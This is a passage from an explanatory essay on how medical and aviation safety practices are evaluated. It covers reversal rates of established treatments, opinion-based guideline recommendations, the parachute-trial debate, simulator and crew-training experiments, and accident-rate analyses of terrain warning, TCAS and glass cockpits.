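| *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, 2003–2017; *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 (24%) | 1,248 (76%) |
| Leading cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 (13%) | 431 (87%) |

Only the 2013 paper separates confirmed practices from those with unclear results. It counted 138 confirmations (38%) and 79 unclear results (22%), so reversals and confirmations were about equally common. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report a reversal rate of 13% because they divided the 396 reversals by all 3,017 randomised trials, including those of new practices. Dividing by only the tests of established practices gives 24%.

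Many of the reversals concern safeguards. Guidelines recommended tight stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those given thigh-length stockings had a clot, compared with 10.5% of those not given them. Adverse events occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. Padded hip protectors did not reduce fractures in a trial of 561 older people. When intensive-care staff wore gloves and gowns for all patient contact, patients picked up resistant bacteria about as often as under usual care.

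Herrera-Perez and colleagues could class a practice as reversed merely because a trial found no statistically significant benefit on an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival. Their list includes yearly mammography from about the age of 40. In a trial of 160,921 women, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the group offered screening, with a margin of error from 34% lower to 4% higher. There may be good reasons not to screen women this young, such as the harm of treating cancers that would never have caused trouble, but this trial did not show that screening fails to prevent deaths. The stockings trial came much closer to showing that stockings fail to prevent clots.

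The standard for calling a practice "established" was also loose. A practice qualified if guidelines recommended it or if people used it outside research, even intermittently. The list includes wearable activity trackers for weight loss, which people can buy without asking a doctor. The total also counts trials rather than distinct practices, so the same practice can be counted more than once. Two of the 20 examples that Herrera-Perez and colleagues describe in detail concern coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart.

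### Why these shares are not a failure rate

Neither the researchers who chose what to test nor the editors who chose what to publish picked practices at random, so the shares in the table don't show that between an eighth and two-fifths of accepted medicine doesn't work.

Suppose doctors use 1,000 practices, of which 100 don't work. Researchers test 30 of those 100, because doubts have spread about some of them, but only 90 of the 900 that work. Because failures are more surprising, leading journals publish two-thirds of them and one-third of the successes. The journals therefore report 20 failures and 30 successes. That is a failure rate of 40%, the same as in the 2013 paper, although only 10% of the practices in use fail.

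These numbers are invented, but there is evidence that leading journals favour striking results. In the 2013 paper, 756 of the 981 articles on new practices (77%) found the new practice better than the standard one. In the complete series of publicly funded trials that Djulbegovic and colleagues reviewed for Cochrane, only slightly more than half of new treatments did better. The two projects defined success differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

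Selection can also hide failures. Doctors who are sure of a practice may refuse to randomise their patients, as happened when Canadian researchers tried to test the pulmonary artery catheter in the 1980s. Some useless practices therefore survive untested. Companies also have little to gain from testing a product that doctors already buy. Only 9% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues found came from trials funded by industry alone, although industry funded 35% to 49% of the trials on the main US register from 2006 to 2014. The true failure rate could therefore be lower or higher than the published shares, though the preference for doubtful practices and surprising results probably raises those shares.

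Estimates vary with how studies are chosen. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* compares seven attempts to list such practices from published research and reports shares from 16% to 46%. The 16% comes from 45 very widely cited studies that had claimed a treatment worked. Later research contradicted seven of them and found smaller effects than originally reported for another seven.

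The counts are most useful for judging accepted practices that have attracted enough doubt for someone to run a large trial, with the result published in a leading journal. These practices fail often enough that their acceptance should carry little weight. The counts are much less useful for judging practices that nobody has seriously questioned.

### Strong recommendations that rest on opinion

Guidelines allow a different check, because their writers usually state how strongly they recommend something and what evidence they have for it. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 11 guidelines from the two main American heart associations and listed all 619 recommendations in the strongest class, used for things doctors should do. They then looked for each one in the guideline's next edition.

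Within one revision, the committees kept 80% of their firm recommendations, weakened or reversed 9% and left out 11%. They kept 90.5% of those based on several randomised trials, 81% of those based on a single trial or on observational comparisons, and 73.7% of those based on opinion.

Recommendations based on opinion were not clearly less likely to be kept than those based on weak data. After Neuman and colleagues adjusted for differences between guidelines, the odds that a recommendation was not kept were about three times as high for opinion as for several trials, and about three and a half times as high for a single trial or observational data. The margins of error for these two estimates overlap widely. The adjustment mattered because the share of recommendations kept ranged from 15% in one guideline to 94% in another.

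Whether a recommendation stays in a guideline is only an indirect measure of whether it was right. According to Penn Today, the magazine of Neuman's university, new research was seldom the reason for a downgrade, and many downgrades may have come from experts reading the same studies differently. Committees can also drop a recommendation because it has become too obvious to include. Among recommendations based on several trials, they left out 5.7% and weakened or reversed only 3.8%, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. An untested opinion can also stay in a guideline indefinitely, so the 73.7% doesn't measure how many expert opinions were correct. The study does show that experts change their minds more often about advice that wasn't based on several trials, even when they gave it in the strongest terms available.

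Cardiologists still depend heavily on advice based on expert opinion. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a review of 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024, found that 46% of recommendations rested on expert opinion and 14% on the strongest grade of evidence. Cardiology is one of the most thoroughly researched fields in medicine, yet the share of recommendations with the strongest evidence hardly changed over those 12 years.

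### Whether to wait for trials

If so much accepted practice lacks good evidence, hospitals have to decide what to do before they have it. American safety experts argued about this in 2002, after a review for the US government graded the evidence on more than 80 hospital safety practices. (The review included Islam and Auerbach's chapter on monitoring during anaesthesia.) A national body planned to use the review to choose practices for hospitals to adopt, so a practice that had been tested in trials might be chosen over one that had not.

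Leape, Berwick and Bates (2002), in *What Practices Will Most Improve Safety*, called the review superb but objected to making trials the main test of a safety practice. They pointed to aviation, which had become very safe through many changes to equipment, procedures and training, few of which had been tested in controlled experiments. The changes made sense and addressed observed problems. On this view, a hospital that waits for proof lets patients suffer harm it already knows how to prevent.

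Shojania, Duncan and colleagues (2002), who had worked on the review, argued the other side in the same issue of the journal, in *Safe but sound*. They were concerned that a hospital that adopts an ineffective safety practice may have to do without one that works. Some practices are common sense and cost almost nothing, but others use money and staff time that could have gone to a different safety practice.

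The two sides differ partly over what aviation's record proves. *Drawing on Safety Practices from Outside Healthcare*, a chapter of the disputed review, warns that the doubt about what made anaesthesia safer also applies to aviation, and that this "tenuous causality" makes it hard for the rest of healthcare to borrow from either field. An industry that makes a hundred sensible changes may become much safer even if 40 of them do nothing. Aviation is therefore good evidence that a field can improve greatly without trials, which is what Leape and his colleagues needed for their argument against waiting. It does not help a hospital that can afford only three of the hundred changes choose which three, except where accident records make it possible to judge a particular change on its own.

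### Practices compared to parachutes

The most famous argument against demanding trials is a 2003 mock review in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, in which Smith and Pell reported that they could find no randomised trials of parachutes. They suggested that the keenest believers in evidence-based medicine should volunteer for such a trial. Everyone knows that parachutes work, because people who fall from aircraft almost always die without one and almost always live with one.

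Yeh and colleagues later ran the trial, asking 92 people to jump from an aircraft with or without a parachute; 23 agreed, as *Clinical Animal Behaviour* recounts. The parachute made no difference to deaths or serious injuries because the aircraft was parked on the ground. Their satire illustrates how a trial can miss a real benefit if doctors enrol only patients who hardly need the treatment. Some specialists say this is why trials found no benefit from stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed kidney arteries. Xu and Prasad (2022), in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, reply that no trial has found that these stents improve outcomes in any group of patients.

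Doctors have defended treatments by comparing them to parachutes, and two reviews checked how often trials supported them. In 2018 Hayes and colleagues went through 822 articles that cited Smith and Pell and found 35 that likened a particular practice to a parachute. Researchers had completed, started or planned trials of 22 of these practices. Six practices had worked, five had not and five had mixed results. Trials of the other six were still running or had stopped early. Xu and Prasad did the same for later articles and found 21 more comparisons. Of the 14 practices that researchers had tested, five had worked, seven had not and two had mixed results.

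Together, the two sets contain 11 successes, 12 failures and 7 mixed results, though at least one practice, the kidney stents, appears in both. Even the successes were much less effective than parachutes. In Hayes and colleagues' set, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients for one to benefit, whereas nearly every parachute saves its user.

These figures are a reason not to use the parachute comparison casually, but they exaggerate how often it is wrong. The 13 practices in the first set that have no trials include mechanical ventilation for injured lungs and surgery to remove blood pressing on the brain. Some of these may really be as effective as parachutes and may never be tested. Some of the trials also don't closely match the claims they are used to check. Xu and Prasad treat one trial as refuting a claim that scanning critically ill patients is common sense, but that trial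 compared immediate whole-body scanning with ordinary, selective scanning. Patients in both groups could have scans, so the trial did not test whether scanning helps.

Treatments with effects anywhere near as large as a parachute's are rare. Pereira and colleagues searched Cochrane's database, covering more than 80,000 practices, and found only one that reliably had a large effect on deaths. An effect that large can be visible without a control group. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* discusses dostarlimab, a drug for one type of rectal cancer. In all of the first 12 patients, the tumour disappeared without surgery or radiotherapy. Luck can't plausibly explain that result, though a vanished tumour is still a proxy for a longer life.

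Leape and his colleagues have the better argument when a safeguard is cheap, is unlikely to do harm and blocks the danger directly. A gas connector that won't fit the wrong outlet, for example, doesn't need a trial. They are also right when the harm is so rare that no trial could measure the safeguard's effect, since waiting for evidence would mean never acting. Shojania and his colleagues have the better argument when a safeguard is expensive, could injure people, or works only through several steps that nobody has observed together. The heart drugs belonged in this second group. They carried a known danger, the case for them depended on a proxy, and a trial of about 1,500 patients was enough to settle the question within a year of treatment.

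When a health service can't introduce a safeguard everywhere at once, it can test the safeguard during the rollout without adding delay. In a stepped-wedge design, which the Norwegian researchers used for the surgical checklist, groups adopt the safeguard at different times, and the periods before adoption provide the comparison.

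## Experiments on pilot training

Hospitals can sometimes adopt a safeguard in random order, as the Norwegian hospitals did with the surgical checklist, but airlines almost never do. Regulators usually require every airline to meet the same standard. Even without that requirement, crashes would be too rare to compare between groups. Suppose a new kind of training halved a fatal accident risk of 1 in 5 million flights. By the formula used earlier for the pulse oximeter, a trial would need about 235 million flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Airlines worldwide make about 40 million flights a year, so the trial would need all of them for nearly 12 years.

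Training is easier to test than most aviation safeguards because researchers can assign individual pilots to different courses and then measure how well each pilot handles a simulated emergency. This performance is a proxy for how often pilots crash.

### Crew resource management

Evaluators of training often use four levels that the American training specialist Donald Kirkpatrick devised. The first is trainees' *reactions*, such as whether they found a course useful. The second is *learning*, which includes changes in attitudes and knowledge. The third is *behaviour*, meaning what people do differently afterwards. The fourth is *results*, which in aviation means fewer accidents. Each level is closer than the previous one to the harm that training is meant to prevent, and harder to measure. A good reaction is a form of perceived effectiveness, and only the fourth level is an outcome measure.

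In aviation, the ladder has been used most to evaluate *crew resource management* (CRM), which is training in teamwork and communication. Airlines developed CRM after accidents in which a working aircraft crashed because the crew worked together badly. In 1978, for example, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem and his colleagues failed to convey their concern about fuel. CRM courses teach junior crew members to speak up and captains to listen. The courses became standard at airlines, although one expert panel gave them low priority.

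*Team training in the skies* (2001), by Salas, Burke and colleagues, reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management (CRM) training in aviation. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying became safer. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), by Salas and other researchers, reviewed 28 more accounts, including some from medicine and offshore oil. Trainees again reacted well, but the results for learning and behaviour were mixed, and the effect on safety was still unknown.

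*Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (O'Connor et al., 2008) found only 16 evaluations with enough data to combine. It reported large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Studies like these express effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.8 means the average trained person does better than about 79% of untrained people.

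A large effect on attitudes is weaker evidence than it seems, because trainees who have spent a day hearing that first officers should challenge their captains know which answers are expected on the questionnaire. Behaviour is better evidence because an observer watches the crew at work. But observers usually score crews on the habits the course taught, so a high score shows that the crew learned those habits, not that the habits prevent crashes.

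*A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) later combined 20 studies of hospital teams in acute care, where harm to patients is common enough to measure. The training had a large effect on knowledge (1.05) and behaviour (1.25) but a small effect on attitudes (0.22). There was too little evidence to tell whether it improved patient outcomes.

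The most encouraging evidence on outcomes such as deaths also comes from medicine. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) compared American veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams with others that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% in the 74 trained hospitals and by 7% in the 34 others. Hospitals were not randomly assigned to train first, and the programme also introduced briefings guided by checklists, so the extra improvement cannot be credited to teamwork lessons alone. The result is still a reason to think that believers in crew resource management (CRM) may be right that it has benefits beyond trainees' enjoyment.

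### Motion in flight simulators

A full-flight simulator stands on six legs that tilt and shift the cockpit as the pilot flies. The legs can reproduce the first jolt of a movement, but their range is too short to reproduce a long turn or a sustained dive. Pilots still preferred simulators with motion in several studies cited by O'Malley and Shedden (2016). According to Zaal, Schroeder and Chung, in *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, about 80% of the roughly 800 training devices that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves have six-axis motion.

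The preference rested on a respectable theory. The balance organs of the inner ear sense sudden movement wherever the pilot is looking, so motion might warn of an engine failure earlier than the instruments do. In 1996 the FAA brought together 19 experts, who agreed that motion should help in this way when pilots cannot see outside, but conceded that nobody had shown that it improved the skills pilots carry from the simulator to the aircraft. In *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation*, Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman describe how opinion later hardened. The main US pilots' union declared in 2007 that it "vigorously disagrees" with using motionless devices for pilots' continuing training and tests. Regional airlines, which pay for simulator time, took the other side. Their association said that motion added 25% to the rent and that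 cheaper devices would let more pilots train.

Bürki-Cohen and colleagues tested the theory in four experiments for the FAA. They chose manoeuvres that experts and earlier research had identified as most dependent on motion, such as continuing a takeoff after an engine fails. In the first three experiments, one group of pilots trained with the simulator's motion on and another trained in the same simulator with it off. Both groups then took a *quasi-transfer* test, in which the simulator with motion on stood in for a real aircraft. The pilots were captains of small turboprops in the first experiment, experienced Boeing 747 crew in the second and new recruits learning the Boeing 717 in the third.

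The experts were right that motion helps warn pilots of an engine failure. During training, 747 pilots who had motion pressed the rudder pedal about 0.3 seconds sooner after an engine failed than those who did not. This advantage disappeared in the test, because pilots who had trained without motion could use the warning as soon as they had it. On one type of approach in the test, the 747 pilots trained without motion kept closer to the runway's centreline than those trained with it. Recruits trained with motion, however, controlled their airspeed better. The researchers considered nearly all the differences too small to matter in practice.

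*Transfer of Training from a Full-Flight Simulator* (Sparko, Bürki-Cohen and Go, 2010) reports the fourth experiment, an analysis of 40 pilots with fewer than 500 hours of flying. Half trained with full motion and half in a cheaper device with only moving seats and a vibrating floor. The few differences between the groups during training mostly disappeared when both took the test with full motion.

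Pilots' preference for motion also looks weaker when they don't know the motion setting. The researchers didn't reveal it in the first three experiments, and very few pilots mentioned it when asked for comments. In a Dutch experiment that Bürki-Cohen and colleagues cite, airline pilots reported feeling motion more than 70% of the time when there was none. A wide, detailed view moving past the windows is enough to create the sensation.

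These experiments make a large benefit from motion unlikely for the pilots and tasks they covered, but they could easily have missed a moderate one. With 20 pilots in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. The researchers also took nearly 80 measurements. If motion had no effect, about four of these would still differ significantly between the groups by chance, so the scattered advantages for either group deserve little weight.

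Zaal and colleagues tested this again with 61 private and other non-airline pilots in a NASA simulator that moves about ten times as far as an ordinary one. The pilots trained on four tasks with no motion, one of two ordinary amounts, or full motion, and all were tested with full motion. Those who had trained with more motion set off fewer repeat warnings while recovering from a stall. But after an engine failure, pilots who had trained without motion reached the pedal in 1.58 seconds, compared with 2.05 seconds for those who had trained with full motion. Five of 17 measures differed significantly, more than chance would usually produce, so training with motion probably changes how people fly, but it doesn't reliably make them better.

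### Novices, experts and real aircraft

*Training Effectiveness of Whole Body Flight Simulator Motion* (De Winter, Dodou and Mulder, 2012) combined 24 experiments. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues reported these effect sizes from the paper while it was in press. A positive number favours training with motion. The categories overlap because each experiment is classified by type of pilot, task and test.

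| Experiments | Effect of motion (d) |
|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Ordinary manoeuvres in aeroplanes | 0.07 |
| Correcting for disturbances in aeroplanes | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Tested in a simulator with the same motion as in training | 1.19 |
| Tested in a real aircraft | 0.10 |

According to AVweb's *Simulator Training*, De Winter and colleagues concluded that simulator motion seems important for complete beginners learning to handle disturbances or unstable aircraft, but not for experts learning manoeuvres in aeroplanes. They found "no evidence that simulator motion improves flight performance in real aircraft". They left open whether experts might still benefit from motion when practising manual control, since airline pilots now leave most of the flying to automation.

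The gap between 1.19 and 0.10 is a reason for caution about simulator tests in general. People who train with motion do much better when the test has the same motion, perhaps partly because they are used to the device. But the real-aircraft figure may understate the benefit of motion. Wind and traffic vary from one flight to the next, which spreads out pilots' scores and so shrinks d even if the benefit is the same. Researchers also can't safely fail an engine at takeoff in a real airliner, so flight tests tend to leave out the emergencies in which motion should matter most. According to Zaal and colleagues, nobody has run such a flight test in a commercial airliner. The 24 experiments go back to the 1960s, and Bürki-Cohen and colleagues object that combining them mixes very different equipment.

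On this evidence, motion changes how a simulator feels and how fast pilots react in it, as the pilots who insisted on it believed, but experienced crews probably don't need it to train well. Insisting on motion does harm if the expense of these simulators means that pilots at small airlines practise less.

### Recovering from upsets

An *upset* is a situation in which an aircraft has rolled, pitched or slowed far outside its normal range, and pilots may have only seconds to recover. In *Airplane Upset Training Evaluation Report* (Gawron and Jones, 2002), a NASA-sponsored study, 40 airline pilots in their first year with their companies faced a series of upsets. The pilots were in five groups of eight. One group had neither upset training nor aerobatic experience, three had one or both, and the fifth had trained in a real aircraft whose computers could imitate the behaviour of a different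 or damaged one. Knotts (2012) says in *Calspan Loss-of-Control Studies Using In-flight Simulation* that the test recreated eight accidents that had destroyed aircraft.

All 40 pilots recovered from windshear, a sudden change in wind, and the NASA summary presents this as a clear sign that training works. This inference is weak because 16 of the 40 had no upset training. US airlines already taught every pilot to handle windshear, and that training may well explain the result, but the experiment included no pilots without it for comparison. Pilots did poorly in several other upsets. Few knew to bank the aircraft when its nose was too high, very few thought of using uneven engine thrust to stop a roll, and recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate.

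Researchers who later reviewed the experiment reported no significant difference between the five groups, but each group had only eight pilots. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.5 standard deviations (d ≈ 1.5), which would put the average trained pilot above 93% of the untrained ones. Upset training could therefore have been quite useful without the experiment showing it.

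Another experiment, for the FAA, tested simulator-trained pilots in a real light aeroplane. The pilots were students at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University with no aerobatic experience. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reports that the students' altitude losses led the researchers to doubt whether airlines' simulator courses teach a typical pilot to recover with minimal loss of height. Results from students in a light aeroplane are a rough guide to how airline captains would perform in a jet, but this experiment avoided the problem of training and testing people in the same machine.

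In a US Navy trial, thirty pilots took classroom lessons, after which ten practised in a simulator, ten practised in a modified Learjet and ten had no further training. The trial's strengths included a control group, tests before and after training, and a second rater who graded the recoveries from video. But everyone took the tests in the Learjet, which gave the group that had practised in it an advantage unrelated to upset skills. Calspan, which operated the Learjet, sells this training. Its president, Knotts, concluded from this and five other studies that practice with upsets improves pilots' skills, and recommended that pilots practise in flight as well as in simulators.

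Pilots are hard to surprise in an experiment because they expect something to go wrong. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) built surprise into the training. Ten pilots practised responding to control failures in an unpredictable order and form, while ten others practised the same responses on a predictable schedule. The pilots with unpredictable training took longer to identify failures during practice but did better in a later test that surprised both groups. The groups performed about equally in tests without a surprise, so an ordinary skills check would have missed the benefit.

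None of these experiments can measure how many accidents a course would prevent. Suppose untrained pilots fail to recover from 40% of staged upsets and trained pilots from 20%. Fatal upsets on real flights would halve only if they resembled the staged ones and the skill lasted until a pilot needed it, which might be ten years later or never. Knotts himself recommends retraining every three to five years. The experiments are more useful for choosing between two courses, because the one that produces better recoveries in a surprise test is probably also better in flight, even if we don't know how many accidents it would prevent.

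## Accident records before and after new cockpit equipment

Simulator tests measure how pilots perform in an experiment, but once thousands of aircraft carry a piece of equipment, researchers can count real accidents. They calculate accident rates, usually per 100,000 flight hours, and compare aircraft with and without the equipment. For example, a fleet with the equipment that has 12 accidents in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3 per 100,000. If a similar fleet without the equipment has a rate of 4, the equipment appears to prevent a quarter of accidents.

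Accident rates per flight hour can mislead. Airlines keep good records of their hours, but US estimates of hours flown by small private aircraft come from a survey that many owners don't answer. Hours are also a poor measure of exposure to some hazards, such as landing accidents, which depend more on the number of landings than on time in the air.

A larger problem is that people may use the two fleets differently. Suppose light aircraft have 0.2 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours on training flights and 1.2 on private trips, and a new instrument changes neither figure. If aircraft with the instrument spend 80% of their hours on private trips and the others spend 20%, with the remaining hours spent on training, the overall rates will be 1.0 with the instrument and 0.4 without it. The instrument will seem to make flying two and a half times as deadly even though it has no effect. Differences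 between pilots can distort a comparison in the same way.

### Terrain warnings

In *controlled flight into terrain*, a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, usually without realising how close it is. *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, found that these crashes killed more than 2,000 people on passenger aircraft between 1976 and early 1982, more than any other cause it listed.

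US airliners had to carry a ground proximity warning system from the mid-1970s. It measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground and sounds an alarm if that height is shrinking too fast. Its main weakness, as Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* explains, is that it cannot detect terrain ahead. An aircraft flying towards a steep mountainside might get a warning too late to climb over it.

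The early system also sounded when there was no danger. The Civil Aviation Authority distinguished false warnings, which come from a technical fault, from nuisance warnings, which occur when the system works as designed but the crew is approaching the ground safely. Nuisance warnings were hard to avoid at some airports, and the regulator feared that crews used to them would dismiss a warning of real danger. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the system reduced crashes but crews sometimes ignored it.

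The regulator examined 17 crashes of fairly modern aircraft into high ground. Nine of the aircraft had no warning system, and two had one that the airline had disabled to keep its fleet uniform. The reviewers judged that a working system would probably have given a usable warning in nine of these 11 crashes. Four other aircraft had a working system. One crew responded correctly, but the alarm had sounded only six seconds before impact. Another had 27 seconds of warning and added power, but turned instead of climbing. A third had 13 seconds and stopped descending, but flew level until a wing struck the top of a mountain. Too little was known about the fourth to assess it.

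The estimate of nine in 11 assumes that crews respond promptly and correctly, which two of these crews did not do. However, a list of crashes leaves out every crew that climbed away in time.

An enhanced system, introduced in 1996, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. According to AINonline's *Time and again EGPWS breaks accident chain* (2008), aircraft with the enhanced system made more than 60 million flights over seven years without a crash of this kind, and pilots reported dozens of times when it had probably prevented one.

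That record is strong evidence even without a trial. If these aircraft would otherwise have flown into terrain once in every 5 million flights, about 12 crashes would be expected, and the chance of having none would be less than 1 in 100,000. The airlines that bought the system first may have had newer aircraft and better-trained crews, so their risk was probably lower to begin with. But even at one crash per 20 million flights, the chance of having none would be only 5%.

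The perfect record ended in 2012, when a Sukhoi airliner hit a mountain during a demonstration flight in Indonesia. The captain had switched off the terrain warnings, apparently believing that the stored map was wrong.

The worldwide rate of these crashes has fallen by a factor of seven since 1998, according to Uniting Aviation, and almost 99% of flights now have some form of terrain warning. Other changes over the same years also helped crews avoid the ground, including satellite navigation, better guidance to runways and more training, and the worldwide figures can't be used to separate their effects from those of terrain warning. Many aircraft already had the older system in 1998, so the decline since then doesn't include any reduction that system had already produced. Terrain warning probably accounts for much of the decline, because it acts directly on the cause of the crash and the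 record of the first equipped aircraft is hard to explain by luck.

Unnecessary alarms persisted after the maps improved. FlightGlobal reports that the British regulator estimated about 26 terrain alerts per million flights and found false alarms seven times as common as genuine warnings. At that rate, a pilot who makes 15,000 flights in a career has only about a one-in-three chance of hearing an alert, and the first one is likely to be false. Few pilots could therefore have learned from their own flights that they were right to trust the system.

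### Collision avoidance

Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare for a useful comparison of accident rates, so researchers estimate the effect of collision avoidance equipment by simulation. The standard equipment is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their instructions so that the crews don't make the same move.

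Engineers rate the system by its *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = (chance of a near-collision with TCAS) ÷ (chance of a near-collision without it)

A ratio of 100% means TCAS makes no difference, and 10% means it removes nine-tenths of the risk. A near-collision here usually means two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) simulated 500,000 encounters between pairs of aircraft, using a statistical model of US air traffic built from nine months of radar data. Each simulated pilot either responded to the advisory after five seconds, at a standard acceleration, or ignored it. The results for version 7.1 appear below beside earlier results for a model of European traffic.

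| Situation | Risk ratio, US model | Risk ratio, European model |
|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| One crew ignores its advisory | 9.6% | 20.2% |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.3% | 22.1% |

In the US model, the remaining risk is six times as high when one crew ignores its advisory as when both comply. TCAS also causes a few near-collisions that would not have happened without it. These add 0.3 percentage points to the risk ratio when both crews comply and 4.3 points, almost half of the total, when one does not.

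The European ratios are higher partly because more aircraft in the European model are climbing or descending, which makes their future height harder to predict. The ratio measures how much risk the system removes from a given set of encounters. Although the US ratio is lower, US aircraft would have about six times as many near-collisions per flight hour even with full compliance, because encounters were about seven times as frequent in US airspace. The system also issues no avoidance instructions close to the ground, where the 2025 collision near Washington happened.

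Estimates of how often crews comply with TCAS advisories vary widely by source. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, surveyed 3,800 pilots for *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) and estimated from their answers that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories. Other sources available at the time put the share anywhere from 1% to 35%. Most of the surveyed pilots who disregarded an advisory without a valid reason said they could see, or thought they could see, the other aircraft.

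Radar recordings show much worse compliance. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories in busy European airspace and found that in the worst cases crews followed only about a third correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the international controllers' federation (IFATCA), reports that overall, crews followed 38% of advisories correctly and flew in the opposite direction in response to 34%.

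These figures are partly due to the strictness of the basic method, which checked whether the aircraft had reached the required rate of climb or descent after eight seconds. A pilot in level flight who reacted within the permitted five seconds and then accelerated at the standard rate would need 8.1 seconds to reach a typical rate of descent. A pilot who was descending when told to climb would need longer, and could appear to be disobeying while pulling up. Compliance was much higher at 12 seconds, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. The pilots' own estimate of 11% was therefore probably too low, although they may have counted a slow response as compliance.

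Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS reduces overall collision risk by a factor of about five, and say that the reduction would be greater if more pilots complied. That is a risk ratio of about 20%, compared with about 2% when both aircraft have TCAS and both crews respond correctly. Some of the difference comes from aircraft without TCAS, but much of it probably comes from crews not responding correctly.

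Records of actual advisories have also helped engineers improve the system. An instruction to "adjust vertical speed" was meant to make pilots climb or descend more slowly, but monitoring showed that some did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off". It is also better at reversing an instruction when the other aircraft moves the wrong way. European researchers had found that earlier software was weak at this before the weakness contributed to the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany.

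### Electronic displays in light aircraft

Electronic displays spread through new light aircraft before anyone had enough accident data to judge them. Until the early 2000s, most of these aircraft had separate round dials for measurements such as height and airspeed. Manufacturers then switched to *glass cockpits*, in which one screen combines the flight instruments and another can show maps, weather and terrain. By 2006, more than 98% of new aircraft from the main manufacturers had glass cockpits.

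The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, expected to find that glass-cockpit displays had made flying safer, but its 2010 study did not show the expected improvements, according to IEEE Spectrum. The study covered 8,364 light aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, of which 5,516 had glass cockpits. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* reports that the aircraft in the study had 266 accidents from 2002 to 2008, 62 of them fatal.

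The Board could estimate flight hours only for 2006 and 2007. Plane & Pilot gives nearly equal total accident rates for those years, 3.71 per 100,000 hours with glass cockpits and 3.77 with dials. But the fatal accident rates were 1.03 with glass cockpits and 0.43 with dials, so flying with the new displays appeared more than twice as deadly. The Board warned that the fatal rates were based on small numbers, and owners of aircraft with dials had answered the survey of flight hours less often.

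The Board separated flights by purpose and found equally low fatal rates for both cockpit types on training flights, but a higher rate for glass cockpits on personal and business flights. The aircraft owners' association AOPA was therefore not quite fair when it objected, in *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions*, that the Board had ignored what people used the aircraft for. The Board also found that the pilots in the glass-cockpit accidents were older, had more flight hours and were more likely to be qualified to fly in cloud. Experienced pilots should have fewer accidents on a given trip, but they may also take longer trips in worse weather.

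The objection to the headline comparison is a good one. Trescott, in *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training*, points out that the fatal accident rate for all US light aircraft in 2007 was 1.18. The rate with glass cockpits was therefore close to normal, while the new aircraft with dials had an unusually low rate. Many of those aircraft may have been trainers.

AOPA's safety institute published a larger follow-up in 2012, Kenny's *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*. Kenny tracked more than 20,000 aircraft built from 1996 to 2010 and compared glass cockpits with dials in similar models. Nobody publishes flight hours by model, so he used *aircraft-years* (one aircraft in service for one year). Light aircraft fly roughly 100 hours a year, so a rate per 1,000 aircraft-years is roughly comparable to a rate per 100,000 hours.

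| Aircraft | Fatal accidents, dials | Fatal accidents, glass | Fatal rate, dials | Fatal rate, glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 (often used for training) | 31 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More powerful models of older design | 60 | 12 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Cirrus and Columbia (powerful new designs) | 6 | 43 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| All three groups | 97 | 59 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The fatal accident rate is lower with glass cockpits than with dials in every group, but higher when the groups are combined, a pattern called *Simpson's paradox*. This happens because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, which have the highest fatal accident rates with either type of display, made up about half of the flying years with glass cockpits and less than 4% of those with dials. The Board's study did not account for this change in the fleet.

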